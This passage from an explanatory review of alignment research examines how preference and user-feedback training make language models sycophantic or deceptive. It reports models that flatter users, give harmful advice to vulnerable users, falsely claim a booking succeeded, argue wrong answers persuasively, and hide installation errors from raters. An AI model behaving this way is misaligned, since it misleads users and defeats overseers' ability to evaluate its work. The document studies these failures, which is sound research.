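A few very good corrections can have the opposite effect. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 5% have a reward of 4. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 70% of mixed pairs, and agreeing answers have an average reward 0.8 higher than corrections. If agreement again starts at 30%, it rises to 35% at β = 0.5 but falls to 24% at β = 1. A developer who knew only that most raters preferred agreement could not predict the result in either example.

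Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, in which case B and the average reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still at least

B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is five percentage points, B must exceed 0.56 to guarantee a positive gap. For a single pair, that is equivalent to raters choosing agreement 64% of the time. The theorem thus covers strong biases much better than mild ones like those in Sharma's regression.

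Raters may favour an answer that agrees with the user because they find it kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that rater is more likely to hold the belief expressed in the prompt. They did not test this conjecture, which would apply to users who rate answers in their own chats.

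### A test with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma's tests, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the one the model has given. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by giving the same model different instructions. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

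Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. That proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger one did not solve the problem.

The team then checked whether these scores predicted the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by whether agreeing or corrective answers had the higher average score, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a separate instruction-tuned model. As predicted, sycophancy increased with N on prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased where correction did. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned version.

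The prediction about direction is well supported, but the estimate of 30–40% is less certain. To produce agreeing answers, the team instructed the model to support the user and never acknowledge a possible mistake. The reward models may have scored the resulting answers higher for their confident, encouraging style, and the team did not control for length or tone. In one of the listed prompt templates, the user also suggests the correct answer, so agreeing would not be a fault.

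### A penalty for agreement

If the learned reward favours agreement, developers can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. This multiplies the average weight of agreeing answers by exp(−βλ). To keep agreement at its starting rate, the new weight must equal that of the corrections, which gives

λ = ln(w₁ / w₀) / β

If w₁ is no greater than w₀, no penalty is needed. In the example with 30% flawed answers, λ is 1 and the share stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't increase agreement, the penalized policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two agreeing answers or of any two corrections, so training can still improve answers within each group.

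A separate value of λ for every prompt would take too much computation and might not work on new prompts. The theory also allows a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps average agreement from rising. Either version preserves whatever sycophancy the starting model had, so a developer who wants less needs a larger penalty.

Shapira's team did not train a model with the penalty. As evidence that the general approach works, they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman detected agreement with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Subtracting the probe's output from the reward made best-of-N selection produce less sycophantic answers. No one has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

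The detector is the weak point. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a model can endorse one by leaving out the evidence against it. Even a fairly accurate detector may fail under optimisation. Suppose it misses a tenth of the agreeing answers in the 30% example, so that 27% of all answers carry a penalty of 1 and 3% escape it. At β = 1, total agreement rises only to 33%. At β = 5, it rises to 87%, nearly all of it from the kind of answer the detector misses. The policy would have become more subtly sycophantic, but the detector would flag fewer answers than before.

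The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so developers need to know which beliefs are false. Without that knowledge, they would penalise a model for agreeing with a user who is right. In subjects where a program can check the facts, it may be simpler to reward correct answers directly.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training can't be the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and report that the largest models Perez's team tested already agreed with users' opinions before RLHF, which neither increased nor removed the tendency. They also note that base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters were sycophantic, but a later test found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models.

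Yao and colleagues suspected that studies disagreed partly because they counted only changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends both on the influence of the user's claim and on how firmly the model held its original answer. The team separated the two by measuring the probabilities of multiple-choice options with and without a claim in the prompt:

gap = ln P(model's own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

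push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, and the claim changes these to 45% and 40%. The gap in log probability falls from 2.08 to 0.12, a push of 1.96. The model's answer stays the same, so a study that counted only changed answers would record no effect.

The team applied this measure to 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to those of an unreliable source. One would expect this from training on text in which professors are usually right.

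The models' tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model, even when both had held those answers equally firmly. When the user named an alternative, most of the trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as uncertain ones. The models apparently learned to comply with an objection rather than weigh it as evidence. These results point to training after the base model, which includes both instruction tuning and preference training.

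Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tried to separate those two stages. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. One benchmark measured how often a model gave up a correct mathematical or medical answer when challenged. Another used Perez's opinion questions, where 50% means that a model agrees with users as often as it disagrees. The third averaged several faults in personal advice, including excessive emotional validation and failure to question the user's assumptions. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

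| Benchmark | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoes an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
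| Sycophantic advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The instruction-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. For advice, most of the increase came during instruction tuning.

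Differences between the tests may explain why base models scored high on the first benchmark even though another study found that they mostly keep their answers. Yang and colleagues challenged models with a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with false justifications and citations, and had another model judge the free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used a single plain objection and a fixed set of options. A base model may keep its answer after a plain objection but change it when given a fabricated citation.

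The small and inconsistent effect of preference training is consistent with Shapira's theory, which predicts less sycophancy wherever the reward favours correction. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise interprets the theory to mean that the direction of the effect depends on bias in the comparisons. The factor p × (1 − p) may also matter, since SmolLM3 already agreed with 92% of opinions before preference training and had little room to agree more. However, the results are evidence against the common assumption that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, at least in these models.

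These results are weaker evidence about human raters, because much of the instruction-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training. Some of the sycophancy may therefore have come indirectly from raters' choices, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence. They also found that, in all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected answers did.

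Preference training can also increase sycophancy when no rater has rewarded an obviously sycophantic answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes experiments with OLMo 3's training process in which pairs of "teacher" models generated the answers to be compared. The ratio between the two teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became, although no individual example contained explicit sycophancy. Filtering out suspect examples worked only if it removed a large part of the dataset.

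The released models score high on all three benchmarks. All three models agreed with more than 90% of users' opinions. When challenged, OLMo 3 gave up correct answers most often, in 68% of cases, compared with 43% for SmolLM3. Its largest late increase in sycophancy came after preference training had ended, when its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they may be a poor guide to the much larger commercial assistants of 2026.

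## What happens when users' own approval becomes the training signal

Developers can also train a model on its users' approval. ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, giving OpenAI judgements it did not have to pay for. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) lists other advantages: satisfied users are good for business, and their feedback could help a model adapt to each person.

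Users often rate answers about their own work, beliefs or quarrels, so they have an interest in favourable ones, whereas a paid rater usually judges answers written for somebody else. Users also rate at once, before they have acted on any advice. If an assistant falsely claims to have booked a flight, the user can give it a thumbs-up weeks before discovering at the airport that there is no booking. And because users rate a single answer, they never see the franker alternative that a paid rater might have compared it with.

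A model also has far more information about a user than about a paid rater. Williams and colleagues point out that an ordinary training prompt doesn't identify who will judge the answer, so the model can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. A user's messages and any stored memory of earlier chats can show what that person wants to hear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed by the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

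OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not say what the primary signal was or how much weight each signal had.

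A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic. Such an answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward but 2 points higher on users' clicks. Training at β = 5 then has these effects:

| Weight of users' clicks in the total reward | Sycophantic answer's advantage | Share of sycophantic answers after training |
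|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.4 | 5% |
| 30% | −0.1 | 21% |
| 40% | +0.2 | 54% |

If the weight starts at 20%, training still reduces sycophancy after one change that adds ten percentage points. After two such changes, training increases it, even though testing either change alone would have shown no rise in sycophancy above its starting rate of 30%.

The two post-mortems differ slightly on the role of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The first describes it as a normal part of OpenAI's training and says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second calls it an additional signal that "likely" amplified the shift, which it attributes to several changes. Neither reports results for the same model trained without the new signal, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

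The update passed most of its tests. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. This result was weak reassurance because A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they share the bias of the new training signal.

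After talking with the model, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their vague unease against favourable numbers. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early use that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

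OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural faults, such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give its testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. These measures would make it easier to catch a sycophantic model after training. OpenAI also said it would explicitly steer models away from sycophancy during training and revise how it used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

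### An experiment with simulated users

OpenAI's account can't isolate the effect of user feedback because several things changed at once. Williams and colleagues had isolated it five months earlier, though only in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and decide which answers earned a thumbs-up. They then trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from individual answers marked good or bad. They repeated this process over several rounds, each time having the updated model talk to new simulated users.

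The simulated users sought help in four settings, and at first all of them gave feedback that a model could exploit. Some told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged them and sometimes explained how. Others asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made these users much more likely to go ahead. In political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions.

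In the fourth setting, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. They could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

Realistically, not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the team repeated that part of the experiment with a mixture of users. Most were independent people who rewarded sound advice, while a minority were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and rewarded harmful validation. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background information in the prompt and gave them harmful answers, while still advising everyone else properly.

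Such a small group can matter because the reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately. Suppose 2% of users are gullible, and a harmful answer gains 1 point of reward with them and loses 1 point with everyone else. A policy that treated all users alike would lose 0.96 points on average by giving harmful answers, so training would discourage such answers. But if the prompt shows that the user is gullible, training raises the harmful answer's probability by the same factor as it would if every user were gullible. A smaller group only means that training has fewer examples from which to learn to tell these users from the rest.

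Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. The first was to mix standard safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at detecting the behaviour, since models trained on exploitable feedback often scored no worse than the original model. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores did not differ.

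The second remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. The team tried several versions, including one guided by written principles and one that used the rejected answers as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

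The experiment shows that a standard training method can teach a model to find and exploit vulnerable users if their feedback rewards it. The simulated users rewarded harm because the team instructed them to, so the results don't show how many real people give such feedback. The team admits that the setting in which users considered a harmful action was unrealistic, and it judged experiments on real people too costly and ethically difficult. Similar behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

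These results make personalisation look riskier. OpenAI responded to the April update partly by offering more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. A user who picks a blunt personality may well get less flattery. But a model that uses someone's messages and stored memories to infer what they will approve of is doing what the simulated therapist did. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

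### Eleven models compared with people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, used deployed models and real people to study social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting what the user literally said. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it disagrees with the user but still flatters them.

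The team gave 11 models three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and 6,560 statements that described potentially harmful actions. The main measure was

endorsement rate = affirming answers / (affirming answers + non-affirming answers)

On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper gives the models' average rate as 48% higher. Its chart labels each model with the difference from the human rate, which suggests that the 48% means percentage points and that the models' rate was about 87%. If it were a relative increase, the rate would be about 58%. The study's headline figure, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is ambiguous in the same way, and the text doesn't include a clarification.

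The Reddit result is easier to interpret because the team chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The human endorsement rate was therefore zero, while the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The forum answered that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". The models' endorsement rate was 47% on the statements about harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

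These rates leave out answers that were neutral or approved only by implication. For a typical model, 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements remained. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues also counted explicit endorsements as a share of all answers. By that measure, most models still endorsed more than people did, but a Qwen model and a small Mistral model endorsed less on requests for advice. The general finding therefore looks sound, but the size of the gap depends on how one treats neutral answers and implicit approval.

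The choice of human baseline also matters, because a friend, a columnist and a Reddit forum would endorse different shares of a person's actions. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply in *Science* to a letter about the study, Cheng's team concedes that any single baseline is imperfect because people use the same model as adviser, editor and assistant.

The comparison does not show why the models behaved this way, because it covers finished products from several developers, none of which was tested both with and without training on user feedback. The April update did not cause GPT-4o's results, because the team tested a version from November 2024. The other models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to models from late 2026.

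### Effects on the people who received the advice

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that someone had posted on Reddit, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The team had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

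The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic answers compared with the critical ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the answer sounded, and the second also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
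|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who had received a sycophantic answer were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. The relative fall in willingness to make amends was 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. A warmer tone did not change the effect on participants' judgement. They trusted an answer less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

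People also liked the answers that had this effect. In the live chat, the sycophantic version scored 8% higher on trust in its competence and 9% higher on trust in its integrity. Participants often described both the sycophantic and critical versions as "objective" or "honest", at about the same rate.

These ratings allow a rough estimate of the effect of training on them. The confidence interval for the live-chat quality ratings implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings are roughly normal, a random participant from the sycophantic group would rate the model higher than a random participant from the other group about 59% of the time. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.37, which would raise the share of sycophantic answers from 30% to 38% at β = 1 and to 94% at β = 10. The estimate probably exaggerates the advantage of sycophantic answers over ordinary balanced ones,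 because the alternative in the experiment was a model instructed to condemn the user. The study had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral answers as approval.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), the letter to which Cheng's team replied, Meng credits the study with a causal link between "model alignment strategies" and people's behaviour. The experiments support a narrower claim. The team randomly assigned participants to different answers, which showed how the answers affected them. But it produced the sycophantic answers by selection or instruction and did not compare training methods.

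### Satisfaction as part of the true target

One counterargument is that users' satisfaction has some real value. A person who asks for a shorter letter or a gentler tone is the best judge of whether they got it, while a contractor has to guess what they wanted. OpenAI still describes feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Comfort can also be valuable in itself, and sometimes the user is right.

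The live-chat experiment cannot rule out this reply. The team deliberately sought conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side, and it had no independent verdict on who was at fault. Participants who became surer of themselves may have been right, and some who talked to the critical model may have become willing to apologise for something that wasn't their fault. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because Reddit users had judged the participant's side to be wrong, though their verdict reflects the norms of one online community.

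User satisfaction is a good guide to quality when users can see everything that matters when they rate. A user can tell whether a letter is short enough, but not whether a booking exists or how their sister would have described a quarrel. In Cheng's live chats, the sycophantic model was much less likely to bring up the other person's point of view, so participants rated its advice without being reminded of what it left out.

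Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to fix sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt a model and keep using it, so they call for outside audits of models before release. Their experiments only partly support the claim about continued use, since they measured whether people intended to return after a single session, and actual use may differ. The April update is evidence both for and against the argument about incentives. Users' approval persuaded OpenAI to release a sycophantic model, but the company withdrew it within days and suffered some damage to its reputation. Public embarrassment works best against flattery that is obvious to everyone, and would do less to correct a model that misled only 2% of its users.

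### Delayed feedback

If users rate responses too early, developers could ask them later, when they have seen the results. OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight is based on this idea, and Cheng and colleagues likewise recommend training for long-term social outcomes. Neither OpenAI's post-mortems nor Cheng's study tested whether this approach works.

Measuring "long-term satisfaction" by whether people keep coming back may reward the same fault, because participants in all three of Cheng's experiments were more inclined to return to the source that had flattered them. Asking about outcomes would be better. If the users in Williams's booking experiment had been asked a week later whether their ticket had arrived, their answers would have exposed the model's false claim that the booking had succeeded. But users whom the model had talked out of the trip would have had nothing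 to report. Similarly, someone who never apologised to a friend can't observe how the friend would have responded.

Later ratings are also harder to learn from. Fewer people will respond, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome, so each rating carries less information about the model's answer. Training for longer-term reward may also be risky, because it gives a model more opportunity to influence the person who will rate it. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps of interaction instead of one or two. They saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but training was very unstable and they attributed the result to their method. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term training improves.

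## Whether training teaches models to make wrong answers convincing

Users often rate an answer before they learn whether it was right, and so do paid raters when a task is too hard or too long to check in the time they have. Their approval then depends on whether the answer looks right, so a model can get it either by being right or by making mistakes that are harder to notice. The hypothesis is that preference training rewards both and therefore makes a model's wrong answers more convincing.

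Training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing even as it makes the model more accurate. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 45% are obviously wrong and 5% are wrong but convincing. Raters can't tell the convincing errors from correct answers, so both get a reward of 1, while obvious errors get 0. At β = 5, the reweighting formula raises the share of correct answers to 90% and convincing errors to 9%, while obvious errors almost disappear. A rater could spot 90% of the wrong answers before training but only about 6% afterwards.

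Accuracy falls if raters slightly prefer convincing errors, perhaps because the errors sound more assertive. With a reward of 1.5 for those errors, 55% of answers after training are convincing errors and 45% are correct, yet raters would approve of nearly all the answers.

### An experiment with time-limited raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the hypothesis on two tasks with known answers, so they could measure correctness, raters' judgements and the training reward separately. In the first task, the model answered questions from QuALITY about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve problems from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run the code on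 sample inputs.

The team used Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, both with 7 billion parameters. They first gave the models supervised training on examples, then trained them with PPO on one of three rewards. For the questions, a general reward model was trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. A task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions.

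For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59. The verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63 and with true correctness at only 0.49.

People then judged answers from before and after PPO without knowing which was which. The team hired 35 raters through Upwork to judge the answers to questions, giving them the passage and three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

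| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column includes only problems the model got wrong both before and after PPO. Approval rose in all three cases, although the models became hardly any more accurate.

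The first two columns also show roughly where the extra approval went. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a correct one raises approval and lowers the error rate. If accuracy did not change at all, then

increase in approved wrong answers = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

Raters approved 14.35 percentage points more wrong programs, which accounts for the whole increase in approval of programs. With the general reward model, wrong answers account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point increase in approval. With the task-specific reward model, raters approved 10.8 points more wrong answers and 4.8 points fewer correct ones.

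Careless raters do not explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more mistakes on answers the model wrote after PPO than on those it wrote before. Raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after PPO, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

Before PPO, a model giving a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After PPO, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more plausible. Its programs also became harder to read. In one case, a student found the error in a pre-PPO program by reading it. The post-PPO program for the same problem was too tangled to follow, so the student wrote three tests, and the program passed them all. But it passed only 33% of the APPS tests, compared with 58% for the pre-PPO program.

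As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem. But on the multiple-choice questions, the control rewarded only the choice of option and ignored the argument, so it gave the model no incentive to write convincing arguments. Raters also often said they were unsure.

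### Missing passages and shortened prompts

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment, but found problems in its code. They describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had co-written the experiment with simulated users described earlier. Their objection is to the claim that Wen's team had observed the effect in "a standard RLHF pipeline". They report these flaws:

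- The reward models never received the passage during PPO. They scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could reward plausibility but could not check correctness. The task-specific model had not seen the passages during its own training either.
- The policy received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question.
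- In the programming task, a limit of 384 tokens cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions. Programs had the same limit, which may have encouraged dense code.

The first clue was that their retrained models answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, either always A or always B. Even before PPO, the original team's model chose B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model. With the original code, the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen's team had found. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to handle the longer inputs. They also asked the policy to reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although an appendix gives the figures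 as 36% and 70%. In the original experiment, it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

In a further run they kept the new model and instructions but removed the passages from the reward model and shortened them for the policy again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, which undermines their claim that the missing information entirely explains the original decline. The change of model or instructions must also have mattered, but they did not test the two separately.

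They also did not repeat the human study, so their rerun can't show whether the answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. In the example at the start of this section, accuracy rose to 90% and nearly all the remaining errors were convincing.

### The original team's reply and the remaining evidence

Wen's team replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate, because real raters have no time to check long documents. Earlier studies of debate had also withheld the passage from judges. The team added that common training software shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had not instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for it, so they still described the deception as unintended, though they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

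The 2024 paper does not mention the missing passages or the shortened inputs, which readers would not expect in a standard pipeline. The judges in the earlier studies also had other help, such as verified quotations and an opposing debater. Wen's own raters had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The raters' limited time is a good reason to use a reward model that misses some errors, but not one that lacks the passage. Nor does limited time explain why the policy should see only the start of the passage, which matters because a policy that can't work out the right answer can increase its reward only by arguing better.

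The human results still show that a model trained on a reward that can't detect errors may learn to mislead people who have the evidence available. But they are no longer good evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect, and the increase of about 24 points in how often people accepted wrong answers should not be treated as typical.

The flaws that Chandna's team found affect the programming result less, because most problem descriptions were complete. The team did not rerun that experiment, but would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the result. The experiment's main weakness is that its reward used only the two easiest tests, when developers with 34 available would normally use more.

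### Raters who see only part of what happened

A model can also gain approval by controlling what a rater sees. For example, an AI agent may run dozens of commands but show the user only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what preference training rewards in this situation.

In their theory, a rater sees some of what happened, guesses the rest and prefers the outcome that seems better on average. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns this apparent value instead of the true one. For any policy, the averages are related by

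apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

A policy's overestimation is the average amount by which raters overvalue what it did, with undervalued cases counted as zero. Its underestimation is the reverse. If training produces a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse, the formula implies that it has higher overestimation or lower underestimation than the best policy. Lang and colleagues call higher overestimation deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better by giving raters false beliefs. They call lower underestimation overjustification, because the policy gives up some true value to prove what it has done.

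One of their examples shows how a policy can learn to hide failures. An agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, which needs them. The attempt succeeds half the time. The whole job is worth 11 points if CUDA installs, −4 if the installation visibly fails and 1 if the agent stops after the drivers. The agent can also suppress error messages, which lowers the value of a failure to −5 because the user dislikes hidden errors. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped early or hid a failure. The rater therefore values that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

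| Agent's choice after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training would therefore teach the agent to hide errors unless the rater was more than 83% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA concealed a failure.

In another example, an agent pays to look diligent. It installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python package, again with a 50% chance of success. The job is worth 6 points if NumPy installs, 0 if it fails and 1 if the agent stops after Python. By default, the log shows failures but not successes, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can prove its success with a long log, but the user finds this annoying. Suppose it costs 1 point. The results depend on how likely the rater thinks it is that an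 agent whose log doesn't mention NumPy has installed it:

| Agent's choice after installing Python | True value | Apparent value if the rater thinks 10% | Apparent value if the rater thinks 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Try NumPy with the default log | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Try NumPy with the long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the rater is sceptical, training favours the long log, although the default log is better for the user. If the rater is trusting, training favours skipping NumPy. The default log never looks best, however trusting the rater is, because skipping NumPy looks just as good as installing it successfully and never produces a visible failure.

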